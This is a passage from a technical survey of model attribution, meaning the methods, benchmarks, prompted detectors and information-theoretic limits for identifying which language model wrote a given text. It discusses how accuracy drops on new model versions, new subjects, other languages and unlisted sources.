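| DA-MTL | 99.6 | 95.3 | 71.1 | 65.0 |
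| Sun and colleagues' method | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |

Sun and colleagues' method misidentifies fewer than one in 200 familiar texts, but more than one in four texts by newer model versions. ATLAS, which compares how well one imitator per model family predicts a text, is barely more accurate on familiar texts but 12 percentage points more accurate on texts by newer versions.

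Accuracy fell much less on new subjects than on new versions, even though Ko and colleagues also changed the instructions in the tests on new subjects. They told each model to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online community. But testing new subjects and new versions separately understates the drop when both change. ATLAS scored less than two points lower on new subjects when the versions were familiar, and ten points lower when they were not.

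Both ATLAS and OTBDetector also became less accurate as later releases moved further from the training version, and on the newest GPT model their accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other. This is a harsh test because the classifiers were trained on only one version of each family. Adding texts from every new release to the training data should improve accuracy, but MAABench doesn't measure by how much.

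More training texts from the old versions help only a little. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method on new versions rose from 60.0% to 71.0% with about 30,000 training texts per family instead of 1,000. ATLAS reached 80.1% with 1,000 texts per family.

The mistakes are also uneven. When both the subjects and the model versions were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. It recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts, but its "Claude" labels were often wrong. Each family supplied the same number of texts, so even if ATLAS had recognised every Claude text, only $100/(100+52.5+24.2)$, or 57%, of the texts it labelled as Claude's would have been Claude's.

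Telling machine text from human text was much more robust than identifying the model. When Ko and colleagues retrained the methods for this task, Sun and colleagues' method still ranked a random machine text above a random human one 99.2% of the time when both the subjects and the model versions were new. The newer models evidently still write like machines, but less like the older models in their own families.

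### A narrower training set

Ko and colleagues also ran the methods on OpenTuringBench, a benchmark from 2025. Its training texts are all news articles, written by seven open models with 4 to 11 billion weights. Random guessing would be about 14% accurate. The next table gives the accuracy in percent on the ordinary test and on five tests with changed conditions.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | DA-MTL | ATLAS |
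|---|---|---|---|
| News articles like those in training | 89.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 70.2 | 83.8 | 89.7 |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Models' rewrites of their own articles | 79.5 | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| Human texts that a model revised or continued | 28.6 | 32.4 | 41.9 |
| Essays instead of news | 41.1 | 62.2 | 95.7 |

OpenTuringBench counts only the essays as out of distribution and treats the other changes as variations within the same domain. The essays come from the same seven models, yet DA-MTL loses 38 points on them, compared with four on MAABench's new subjects. This is probably because MAABench's training texts include four kinds of writing. A classifier trained on them gains little from a clue that works only in news articles, because it must also handle product reviews, but one trained on OpenTuringBench can rely on such a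 clue. The two benchmarks also cover different models, so the gap may have other causes, but it is some reason to collect several kinds of training text even when an investigator expects only one.

ATLAS's 33.5-point lead over DA-MTL is more reliable than the comparison with Sun and colleagues' method. DA-MTL was run here with its detection half switched off, which leaves a single layer on top of the same embedding model, essentially the same design as theirs. The two methods perform almost identically on MAABench, so the gaps between them here, 21 points on the essays and 10 on ordinary news, probably reflect these particular training runs.

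The drop in accuracy at higher temperatures is surprising, because Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could barely detect which sampling settings were used to generate a text. But a classifier trained to identify models using only low-temperature text may rely on phrases that a small model repeats almost word for word at low temperature, and those phrases become rarer as the temperature rises.

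### Other prompts and tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested their classifier on answers to prompts from other collections and reported smaller losses than these. Their test is closest to MAABench's "new subjects" column, where the same method lost less than five points. They kept the same models and versions, whereas MAABench's largest losses come from new versions. Their texts were also all ordinary chat answers, with no restrictions on length or formatting. Habits such as opening with "Certainly!" or putting key points in bold carry over easily from one set of questions to another, and MAABench's instructions rule out most of them.

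Modarres and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models from eight families. They trained on three sets of prompts and tested on the fourth, for each set in turn. Accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with 12.5% for chance, and was about six points higher when all four sets appeared in training. Two of the sets came from the same source, so each was tested with the other in the training data, and accuracy on them was 84.2% and 81.4%. Accuracy on the two sets from separate sources was 68.6% and 67.9%. An average over several test sets can therefore overstate accuracy on texts from a new source.

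Accuracy depended much more on the kind of task than on the choice of collection. It was 95% for arguments and advice, 85% for explanations and 36% for rewrites. Each figure is based on 40 prompts, but the gap of nearly 60 points between the highest and lowest is too large to be explained by sampling error. Scores were also low on OpenTuringBench's revised and continued human texts. A classifier may therefore do well on a phishing email that a model wrote from scratch but badly on a student's essay that the model only polished.

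Even the software used to collect the texts can affect accuracy. Żatuchin gathered answers about gifts, companies and products from five deployed systems, and a classifier based on character sequences named the right system 97.8% of the time. He then held out one batch of answers about companies' reputations, which a different script had collected with web search switched on and with many prompts that asked for sources. The classifier, trained on the rest, recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers but none of Grok's 120. Nobody recorded which version of Grok had written the gift answers, so a change of version may also explain the failure.

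### Other languages

A classifier trained on English counts English words, so it would probably fail on Spanish or Chinese. Multilingual embedding models could help because they give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings in different languages. If a language model's writing patterns also look similar across languages, a classifier built on such embeddings could recognise them in a new language without labelled training examples in that language.

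La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages, written by seven models and by human journalists. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old. Results are given as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight sources, for which random guessing gives 0.125. Training on all 18 languages gave 0.93. With training on a single language, the best method's average across the languages was 0.43 for English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian.

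Accuracy varied widely between the languages in these averages. One classifier trained on Spanish scored 0.90 on Spanish and 0.87 on Portuguese, but 0.12 on Chinese, which is no better than guessing. Training on the same total number of texts, split equally between English, Spanish and Russian, gave 0.72, so varied training data helps here too.

La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian transfers well because its many word endings lead a classifier to learn deeper patterns than English does. Part of the advantage comes from testing on related languages, since eight of the 18 are Slavic. But this can't explain all of it, because Russian was also a better training language than Spanish for Greek, Arabic and Chinese.

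A newer benchmark, *MultiGhostBench*, contains 928 books that five recent models wrote in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual embedding model, on books in one language and tested it on the others. With 10 to 30 training books per model, Italian was the best training language, with an average macro-F1 of 0.894. Russian was the worst, with 0.410, which contradicts the idea that it is generally the best choice. The classifier trained on Italian reached 0.981 on Spanish. Chinese was again the hardest language to transfer to, with an average of 0.582.

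The ranking of the languages in MultiGhostBench is uncertain because each language has only 22 to 28 qualifying test books, so a single misclassified book can move a score by several points. When Greco and colleagues used only one to five training books per model, Spanish came first and German last.

Modarres and colleagues found much weaker transfer between English, Persian and Chinese. Their classifier was 81.4% accurate when trained and tested on English. The table shows its percentage accuracy on languages it wasn't trained on, using embeddings, simple counts of layout and punctuation, or all features except words and characters. Chance is 12.5%.

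| Training language | Test language | Embeddings | Layout and punctuation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Persian | 32.6 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| English | Chinese | 40.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Persian | English | 16.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Persian | Chinese | 24.4 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| Chinese | English | 30.0 | 27.3 | 36.4 |
| Chinese | Persian | 39.4 | 32.9 | 35.5 |

Classifiers based on layout and punctuation do about as well as those based on embeddings, so part of what stays the same between languages is probably how often a model uses lists, headings and commas. When the researchers again subtracted the average embedding for each prompt, accuracy rose to between 44.8% and 59.5%. The subtraction also removes any effect of the language that is the same for every model.

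Several differences could explain why Greco and colleagues' scores are so much higher. They had five candidates instead of eight, and they fine-tuned the embedding model instead of using fixed embeddings. Their texts were also far longer. XLM-RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so they split each book into pieces and averaged the predictions. An average book yields more than 150 pieces, and a weak tendency in each can add up to a reliable answer.

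### Short texts and program code

A simple model shows how quickly evidence accumulates with length. Suppose each 50-word piece of a text gives some evidence for one of two candidates. On average the evidence favours the true source by $\mu$, but it varies from piece to piece with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the pieces are independent, the total over $m$ pieces has mean $m\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{m}\,\sigma$. When the totals follow a bell curve, the classifier is right with probability

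$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{m}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on 50 words would then be right 69% of the time on 200 words, 84% on 800 and 98% on 3,200. Real texts gain less, because a model that uses a phrase once is likely to use it again.

How much text a classifier needs depends heavily on which clues remain. Żatuchin cut every answer to its first 800 characters, roughly 130 words, and accuracy among the five systems fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%. Those answers kept their layout, and 24 measures of formatting, punctuation and word length were enough for 95.8%. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped their answers, and 50 words then gave at most 27% accuracy among eight families. Accuracy on an unaltered 50-word excerpt should fall somewhere between these results. Such an excerpt is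 a poor basis for naming a model if it is plain prose with few stock phrases.

Classifiers can detect machine writing even in very short texts, though this is easier than identifying which model wrote them. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote This Line?*, collected classical Chinese poems by modern poets and by four language models. The poems average about 60 characters and follow strict rules of rhythm and rhyme, which leave a writer little freedom. A fine-tuned classifier still reached a macro-F1 of 0.86. This score may be slightly too high, because the researchers split the poems at random, and the models had written many of theirs to the titles of human poems in the same collection, so poems with the same title could appear in both the training and test sets.

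Program code is also tightly constrained because it has to run, but language models, like programmers, still choose variable names, comments, spacing and how to divide a task into functions. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of five models had written a program about 95% of the time, close to the results for chat answers. The classifier was tested on familiar material, so it may be less accurate on new model versions and new kinds of program. Some of these clues are also easily lost, because many programmers run an automatic formatter that rewrites all the spacing, and renaming variables takes little effort.

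### Sources that are not on the list

In all of these tests, the true source is one of the candidates. In practice, the source may be a human or a model released after the classifier was trained, and a closed-set classifier will still attribute the text to one of the candidates.

A classifier can report a high probability for one of its candidate models even when an unknown model wrote the text. The usual formula turns the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to one, so only the differences between the scores matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts by model A or model B normally get a log-likelihood of about −300 under the right model, and that a text by an unknown model gets −500 under A and −505 under B. Both models fit the text badly, but A fits it better by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the classifier reports a probability of 99.3% for A.

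The common remedy is a rejection threshold $\tau$. The classifier outputs the most likely candidate only if that candidate's probability is at least $\tau$, and otherwise gives no answer. Greco and colleagues chose a threshold for each method and language, and tested it by leaving one of the five models out of the training data. For books by the missing model, giving no answer counted as correct.

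With the larger training sets, XLM-RoBERTa's macro-F1 averaged 0.48 lower on books by models missing from its training data than on books by familiar models. In English, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.33. In three of the six languages, XLM-RoBERTa did worse on books by missing models than a version trained on fewer books. Greco and colleagues suggest that more training made it overconfident, so that it assigned unfamiliar books to a known model instead of rejecting them.

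A simple n-gram classifier scored at least 0.94 in five of the six languages on books by models not on its list. But its threshold for Italian was 0.946, and such a strict threshold also rejects many books whose author is on the list. The next table shows the macro-F1 of this classifier, trained on Italian, with and without the threshold.

| Test books by known models | No threshold | With threshold |
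|---|---|---|
| Italian, familiar genres | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Italian, new genres | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| English | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Chinese | 0.18 | 0.00 |

In Greco and colleagues' tests, the classifier usually ranked the right model first in every language except Chinese, even in Russian, which uses a different alphabet. It was never confident enough to pass the threshold, and the paper concludes from the results with thresholds that n-gram methods depend on the language and barely transfer. The rankings suggest that they transfer better than that. The transfer may come from punctuation and spacing, which one of the classifier's feature sets keeps while replacing every letter with the same placeholder.

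The same confidence threshold therefore explains both the success on unknown models and the failure on new languages. An unfamiliar author and an unfamiliar language both lower the classifier's confidence, and the threshold doesn't distinguish between the two causes. It is also hard to set well, and Greco and colleagues had only ten books per language for setting theirs.

A confidence threshold is reliable only if the classifier's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two. For Żatuchin's classifier, the gap was 3 percentage points on familiar kinds of answers and nearly 10 on a new subject area. Another classifier in the same study used summaries of which brands each system recommended. When applied to a different subject area, it assigned all 22 test cases to the wrong system with an average confidence of 76%, high enough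 that most thresholds would have let these errors through.

Another approach is to add an "unknown" class and train it on texts by models outside the list, as Dietrich did with two open models. This should work for those models and for others that write like them. But the class contains only the models that the researcher collected, so a new model that writes more like Claude than like any of them will probably still be classified as Claude. Requiring several classifiers to agree has the same weakness, as Bitton and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1 showed.

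How much these errors matter depends on how common unlisted sources are. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of texts by listed models and 30% of texts by others. If a fifth of all texts come from unlisted sources, then

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.30}{0.2\times 0.30 + 0.8\times 0.95} \approx 7\%$$

of the texts to which it gives a name have an author who isn't on the list. If half of all texts do, the share rises to 24%. These errors come on top of its mistakes among the listed models.

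### Judging a reported accuracy

Anyone who wants to rely on a published accuracy can check the following points:

- How many candidates were there, and how accurate would it be to always name the most common one?
- Which model versions wrote the training texts, and how many newer ones have come out since?
- Did the test texts differ from the training texts in subject, task, language and collection method, and did the researchers ever change several of these at once?
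- How long were the test texts, and did they keep their original formatting?
- When the classifier names a particular model, how often is that name right? The overall accuracy doesn't answer this.
- Could the classifier decline to answer? If so, how many texts by unlisted models did it still attribute to someone, and how many texts by listed models did it reject?

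## Asking a language model to name the source without training

People do badly at this task. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Sun and colleagues were only 60% to 70% accurate at telling two models apart by eye, even though they were studying those models at the time. Most readers would probably do no better.

Anyone can paste a passage into a chat window and ask a large language model which model wrote it, without collecting any training texts. The request is zero-shot if it includes no labelled examples. The model may have an advantage over a human reader because its training data includes far more machine-written text than a person reads. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the better-quality web text from August 2026 was machine-written.

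### What forty examples change

Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to name the source of 900 political analyses from the set used to train the T5 classifier. The model received them one at a time, with a list of the four possible sources, and was right 70.4% of the time. Chance is 25% with four candidates, although the paper gives it as 20%.

Dietrich mainly reports macro F1, which was 0.705. With recall $R$ for the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds, and precision $P$ for the share of answers naming that source that are right, the F1 score is

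$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The next table gives Claude's results for each source. The precision column follows from the other two.

| Source of the text | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 81 | 0.881 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.1 | 74 | 0.764 |
| Mistral Large | 43.6 | 91 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2 | 56 | 0.588 |

Claude's F1 scores for Mistral and GPT were almost the same, but its errors were different. It missed more than half of Mistral's 225 texts because it answered "Mistral" only about 108 times, though nine out of ten of those answers were right. It answered "GPT" about 250 times, and nearly half of those answers were wrong.

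Dietrich then put 40 labelled examples into the prompt, one from each of the four models for each of ten statements. He tested Claude on analyses of the other 45 statements. Macro F1 rose to 0.996, with about four mistakes in 900 texts, compared with about 266 without examples.

The small T5 classifier reached 0.991 in cross-validation and 0.978 on analyses of 24 further statements, although it also had to recognise the "unknown" class. T5 had learned from labels that Claude produced with the 40 examples, so the two methods were not independent. They differ most in how many labelled texts they needed, and T5 needed about 440 to come close to Claude's score.

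Examples helped Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, much less. Without them, it was right about 24% of the time, no better than guessing. Dietrich ran this test on only about 200 texts, all about the same ten statements, so the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. With examples, on the full 900 texts, its macro F1 was only 0.387, and it correctly identified 15.1% of GPT's texts and 4.9% of Gemini's.

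### Telling styles apart without knowing whose they are

The 40 examples did not change Claude's weights, so Claude must already have been able to tell the four styles apart but lacked the right name for each. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept calling claims "not verifiable as stated", and a few labelled analyses are enough to connect this phrase with GPT. Claude could hardly have learned the connection from the web, because the phrase is probably how GPT responds to this kind of prompt and may be rare in its other writing.

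The examples may also have helped by showing Claude which features vary between sources. A study of program code tests more directly whether a model can separate two styles and still get the names wrong. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed language models two solutions to the same short Python problem. The prompt named both authors, in random order, and asked which solution one of them had written. For many pairs, the researchers asked about each author in turn. A model that answers at random will pick different solutions for the two authors half the time, and in those cases its two answers are equally likely to be both right or both wrong.

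Given solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Opus's solution for only 7.8% of the problems, far below the 50% expected by chance. It attributed both solutions correctly for only 7.0% of the problems and swapped the two attributions for 68.1%. Reversing its answers about Opus would have made them 92.2% accurate.

The mistake arose because GPT-5.3-Codex usually attributed the solution with a docstring, a short description of what the function does, to Claude. Gemini's solutions nearly always began with a docstring, while only 7 of Opus's 257 solutions had one. Choosing the documented solution would have been a good guess for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote docstrings in 98% of its solutions. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex either relied on a stereotype of Claude or attributed the more polished code to the model it judged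 stronger, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some models did better on other pairs. Grok-Code-Fast-1 picked out Claude Haiku's solutions from DeepSeek's 81.6% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 89.0% of the time. On the same pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose Claude's longer solution regardless of which model it was asked about, so it scored 77.3% when asked to pick Claude's solution and 27.1% when asked to pick DeepSeek's. The first score alone would have suggested that it knew Claude's style.

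The same study trained a simple classifier on character sequences and gave it the same kind of choice. It was right for 74% to 100% of problems, depending on the pair of models. The code contained evidence of which model wrote it, and the classifier learned to use that evidence from labeled examples.

### Naming the laboratory from a single text

A list of candidates makes the task easier, because a model only has to decide which of a few names fits best. Dietrich did not test how much the list helped. Desai and colleagues, whose detectors' descriptions of each laboratory's style appeared earlier, gave no list at all. Their 34 models, from 11 laboratories, had come out between September 2024 and October 2026, and each wrote from the same 75 prompts:

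- Twenty-five prompts asked for short stories. The median story had 2,008 words.
- Twenty-five gave the topic and length of a real news article from October 2026. The median article had 874 words.
- Twenty-five asked for an opinion piece on a set question. The median piece had 1,008 words.

Five language models acted as detectors. Each received one text at a time, without web access or examples, and had to name the developer, the model family and the exact version, and state its confidence. For a story about two brothers adrift in the Gulf, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Gemini 3 Flash, with 40% confidence. It gave the mixture of curly and straight apostrophes as the most specific clue and wrote that the style alone "could fit several models".

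The table shows how often each detector was right, in percent. The last two columns split the laboratory results by who wrote the text.

| Detector | Exact model | Family | Laboratory | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Texts from the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.7 | 41.0 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 |
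| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.1 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 |

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on 973 texts from the three big laboratories. Both were on Claude Opus 5.5 texts of just over 520 words, which were among the shorter ones in the collection. Gemini 4 Argon also did slightly worse on shorter texts, scoring 94.7% on those of 500 to 999 words and about 99% on longer ones. The results therefore don't show how well these models would do on a 100-word product review.

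The two weakest detectors mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never answered Google. It scored 11.1% overall, slightly below the 11.8% it would have scored by always answering "Anthropic". Barkhordar and Thapa mention similar results by Bai and colleagues (2025), in which models identified sources at close to chance accuracy and mostly named a few leading families.

GPT-6.1 Sol's failure is more surprising, because it is good at recognising machine writing. In a separate test of telling human prose from model prose, it scored 93.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. Yet Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for nearly all texts from the big three, while Sol did so for well under two thirds. A model can evidently recognise machine writing well without being good at identifying its source.

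The 99.8% is recall, and Fable 5.2's precision was much lower. It was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". These figures imply that it gave one of the two names to about 1,350 texts, although the two companies' models had written only 599. It named the eight smaller laboratories less often, but was right 79% of the time when it did.

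These precisions depend on the mix of texts. The eight smaller laboratories supplied 62% of this collection. If they supplied only a tenth of the texts an investigator sees, an answer of "OpenAI" would be right much more often.

### Why recent models go unnamed

A trained classifier can name any source for which somebody has collected texts. A language model given no examples can use only what it learned about other models from its training data, which limits how recent a source it can name.

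Fable 5.2 identified the exact version less often for newer models. It named the exact model for 64% of the texts from the three models, out of 34, that were released before mid-2025. For the seven released later in 2025, the published totals imply about 24%. For the 24 released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts, and Opus 5.5 for none. The three best detectors usually named an older model from the same laboratory.

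A detector can fail to name a model even if that model was released before the detector's training data ends. Fable 5.2's knowledge runs to June 2026, about four months after Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released and about three months after GPT-5.4. Recent models are probably harder to name because people who publish machine-written text seldom say which version wrote it. Reliable samples labeled with a version number take time to accumulate, and until they do, older model names are far more common.

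The laboratory behind a text is easier to identify than the specific model, because a new release often writes like its predecessors. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a week before GPT-6.1 Sol and three weeks before Gemini 4 Argon, so Opus 5.5 can't have learned from published text by either, but it still recognised which laboratory their texts came from. This method works only while a laboratory's style stays recognisable, and it failed for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose writing is closer to Claude's.

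Desai and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models so reliably because it is so common in the detectors' training data. The three companies also have the largest shares of machine-written text in estimates by Pangram Labs, a detection software company that employs one of the researchers. Another possible cause is that smaller laboratories may have trained their models on the three companies' outputs, which would make those models hard to recognise however much of their text was in a detector's training data. The researchers think both causes contribute.

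Their experiments with human authors make the first cause more plausible. They asked the same kind of question about Reddit comments posted after Opus 5.5's release, again without candidates or examples. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing else in the same forum over the past year, and for 69% of comments by those with more than 500 posts. Distillation can't explain that difference, which suggests that a model gets better at recognising an author's new writing when it has probably read more of their earlier writing.

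### Choosing between a prompt and a classifier

None of these studies compared the best prompted models and the best classifiers on the same prose. The tests also differ in ways that favour the prompted models. Ko and colleagues used texts of 90 to 220 words without lists or headings, whereas Fable 5.2 was typically given texts of 900 to 2,000 words with their original punctuation. Desai and colleagues did compare a prompted model and a trained detector on the same documents, but on the easier question of whether a human or a machine wrote them. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's detector each found 97% of the wholly machine-written texts, with almost no false alarms.

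With that caution, prompted models look stronger on new releases from the big laboratories. ATLAS, the best classifier in Ko and colleagues' benchmark, reached 84.3% on newer versions. Fable 5.2 stayed near 100% on texts written by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and most of those texts came from 2026 models. Trained classifiers have the advantage on models from smaller laboratories. Someone who wants to recognise Kimi K3 can collect a few thousand texts from it and retrain a classifier, but can't retrain Fable 5.2.

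Adding examples to the prompt, as Dietrich did, might solve this. Desai and colleagues gave their detectors no examples, so it is unclear how much examples would help Fable 5.2 with the models it can't name. Examples also make the prompt much longer when there are many candidates. The texts in Desai and colleagues' collection average 1,881 tokens, so one example from each of the 34 models would add about 64,000 tokens to every question.

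Even when the prompt contains no examples, the cost of asking a language model grows with the number of texts. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) describes trained attribution methods as resource-intensive and dependent on carefully chosen data, but most of those resources are used before the classifier identifies any text. In Desai and colleagues' test of human and machine writing, prompting a model with 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words cost $195 with Fable 5.2, $55 with Opus 5.5 and $11 with Gemini 4 Argon. The Argon price includes a discount for sending requests in bulk, and the longer texts in the attribution test would cost more.

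Suppose that collecting texts and training a classifier costs $5,000 (an invented figure) and that running it costs almost nothing. At the prices above, the classifier becomes cheaper than Fable 5.2 after about 26,000 documents, and cheaper than Argon after about 450,000. A teacher with a few suspicious essays would therefore do better with a prompt, and a website that checks millions of posts with a classifier, even if the classifier had to be retrained several times a year.

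Prompted models also explain their answers in words, with quotations that a reader can check. A list of weighted phrases from logistic regression is harder to read, but it shows what the classifier used. A language model's explanation may leave out what decided the answer, as the experiment with altered dates suggested.

A trained classifier gives a probability for every candidate, while the prompted detectors gave a single confidence number for the exact model version. A detector could therefore correctly name Google as the developer but report a confidence of 40%. These numbers also aren't comparable between models. When asked to name human authors, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% on public texts and was right for 27% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest confidence of any detector and did very poorly.

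A language model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Fable 5.2 named the same Reddit account in all five attempts for only 32.6% of comments. When its answer changed, it mostly switched from one wrong name to another. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time, which helps if someone has to defend the result later.

Either kind of confidence is useful only if the investigator knows how often answers at that level are right. Measuring this requires texts from known sources that resemble the disputed one, so an investigator who prompts a model can skip collecting training texts but still has to collect test texts.

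## How much information about its source a text carries

A classifier's accuracy depends on how much information the texts carry about their source and how well the classifier uses that information. Statistical theory helps separate the two by defining the best accuracy any method could reach on a given kind of text. It also lets researchers use a real classifier's results to derive a minimum for the amount of that information in the texts.

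### The best possible accuracy

Take two models, A and B, that are equally likely to have written a text. Let $P_A(x)$ be the probability that A writes exactly the text $x$, and $P_B(x)$ the same for B. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, but suppose a classifier did. Its best rule would be to name the model with the higher probability of writing the text. Its accuracy would then be

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\left(P_A(x),\,P_B(x)\right)$$

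The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since each model's probabilities add up to 1, the best accuracy becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\left|P_A(x)-P_B(x)\right|$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two models are equally likely to write any given text and 1 if they never write the same text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same result for telling human from machine writing, and points out that perfect accuracy is possible only if the two sources can never produce the same text. Two chatbots will sometimes both answer a question with "Yes", so some error is unavoidable.

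A real classifier can't beat the ideal rule, so the total variation distance (TV) between two models' outputs is at least twice the classifier's accuracy minus 1. Sun and colleagues' classifier told ChatGPT and DeepSeek apart 97.2% of the time, so their TV is at least 0.944. It told the two sizes of Llama 3.1 apart 61.4% of the time, which gives a minimum of only 0.228.

The best trained classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on how accurately a text's source can be identified, and the upper limit is unknown. On the same stripped chat answers, a classifier based on word and phrase counts reached 85.5% accuracy and a fine-tuned embedding model reached 95.1%, so the first result alone would have underestimated the limit by more than nine points.

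The lower bound on total variation distance (TV) depends on the classifier's true accuracy, which a test only estimates. With 2,000 test texts, a score of 97.2% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the standard error of the TV bound is twice that. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops bounds that account for this sampling error, including when the classifier is trained on separate data.

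The best possible accuracy also depends on the classifier's input, and it cannot rise when formatting is deleted or fall when the prompt is added. Modarres and colleagues reached 83.8% by subtracting the eight models' average embedding, which requires every model's answer to the prompt. Their result is therefore a lower bound on the best possible accuracy only for an investigator who has all of those answers.

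### From accuracy to bits

Accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidate models are hard to compare. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of five equally likely models takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits.

Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, limits how much uncertainty about the source can remain once a classifier with error rate $e$ has given its answer. Someone who hears the answer still has to learn whether it is right, which takes on average

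$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. If it is wrong, they also have to learn which of the other $k-1$ models wrote the text. That takes at most $\log_2(k-1)$ bits, and it is necessary only in a share $e$ of cases. The text must therefore have supplied, on average, at least

$$\log_2 k - h(e) - e\log_2(k-1)$$

bits about its source. For the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues reached with five chat models, $e$ is 0.029, so the minimum is

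$$2.3219 - 0.1894 - 0.0580 \approx 2.07$$

The table applies the same steps to some of their other results. With five candidates, the last term of the formula is $2e$.

| What the classifier could use | Accuracy (%) | $h(e)$ | $2e$ | Bits, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 97.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| Counts of words and two-word phrases | 85.5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| Markdown formatting alone | 73.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
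| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| The first token | About 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

These bounds can't be added. The ones for phrases and formatting sum to 2.37 bits, more than the 2.32 it takes to name the source with certainty. The two kinds of clue overlap: if "Below is" has already given ChatGPT away, its bold labels add little. Writing $S$ for the source, $W$ for the words and $F$ for the formatting, the rule is

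$$I(S;W,F)=I(S;W)+I(S;F\mid W)$$

where the last term is what the formatting adds for someone who already knows the words. It could be close to zero.

The 95.1% accuracy on text stripped of formatting and punctuation implies at least 1.94 bits, which is 0.13 bits less than the figure for the full text. Both figures are minimums, so the difference between them doesn't show how much information the formatting and punctuation added.

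Fano's bound is conservative because it assumes that errors are spread evenly over the four other models. The real errors are probably uneven, since ChatGPT and DeepSeek were harder to tell apart than any other pair. If every wrong answer named one predictable alternative, the last term would be zero, and 97.1% accuracy would imply at least 2.13 bits.

These figures apply only to the prompts and candidate models tested. Identifying which of eight model families wrote a text takes 3 bits. Modarres and colleagues' results imply a lower bound of 2.60 bits for an answer that argues a case or gives advice, but only 0.26 bits for a rewrite of a given passage. The choice of candidates matters as much. Sun and colleagues' classifier extracted at least 1.71 of the 2 bits needed to distinguish four model families, but the lower bound fell to 0.39 bits when the candidates were four sizes of Qwen2.5.

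A low figure can also result from the classifier's limits. Ko and colleagues' ATLAS extracted at least 2.29 bits from familiar kinds of text, but its score of 74.3% on new subjects and new model versions implies a minimum of only 0.99 bits. A classifier trained on these newer texts may extract as much information from them as ATLAS did from the familiar ones.

### How small differences add up

Two models can make nearly the same choices at every step and still be easy to tell apart over a whole text. The ideal classifier compares $P_A(x)$ with $P_B(x)$, and the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over the tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ of the text:

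$$\log\frac{P_A(x)}{P_B(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_A(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}{P_B(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}$$

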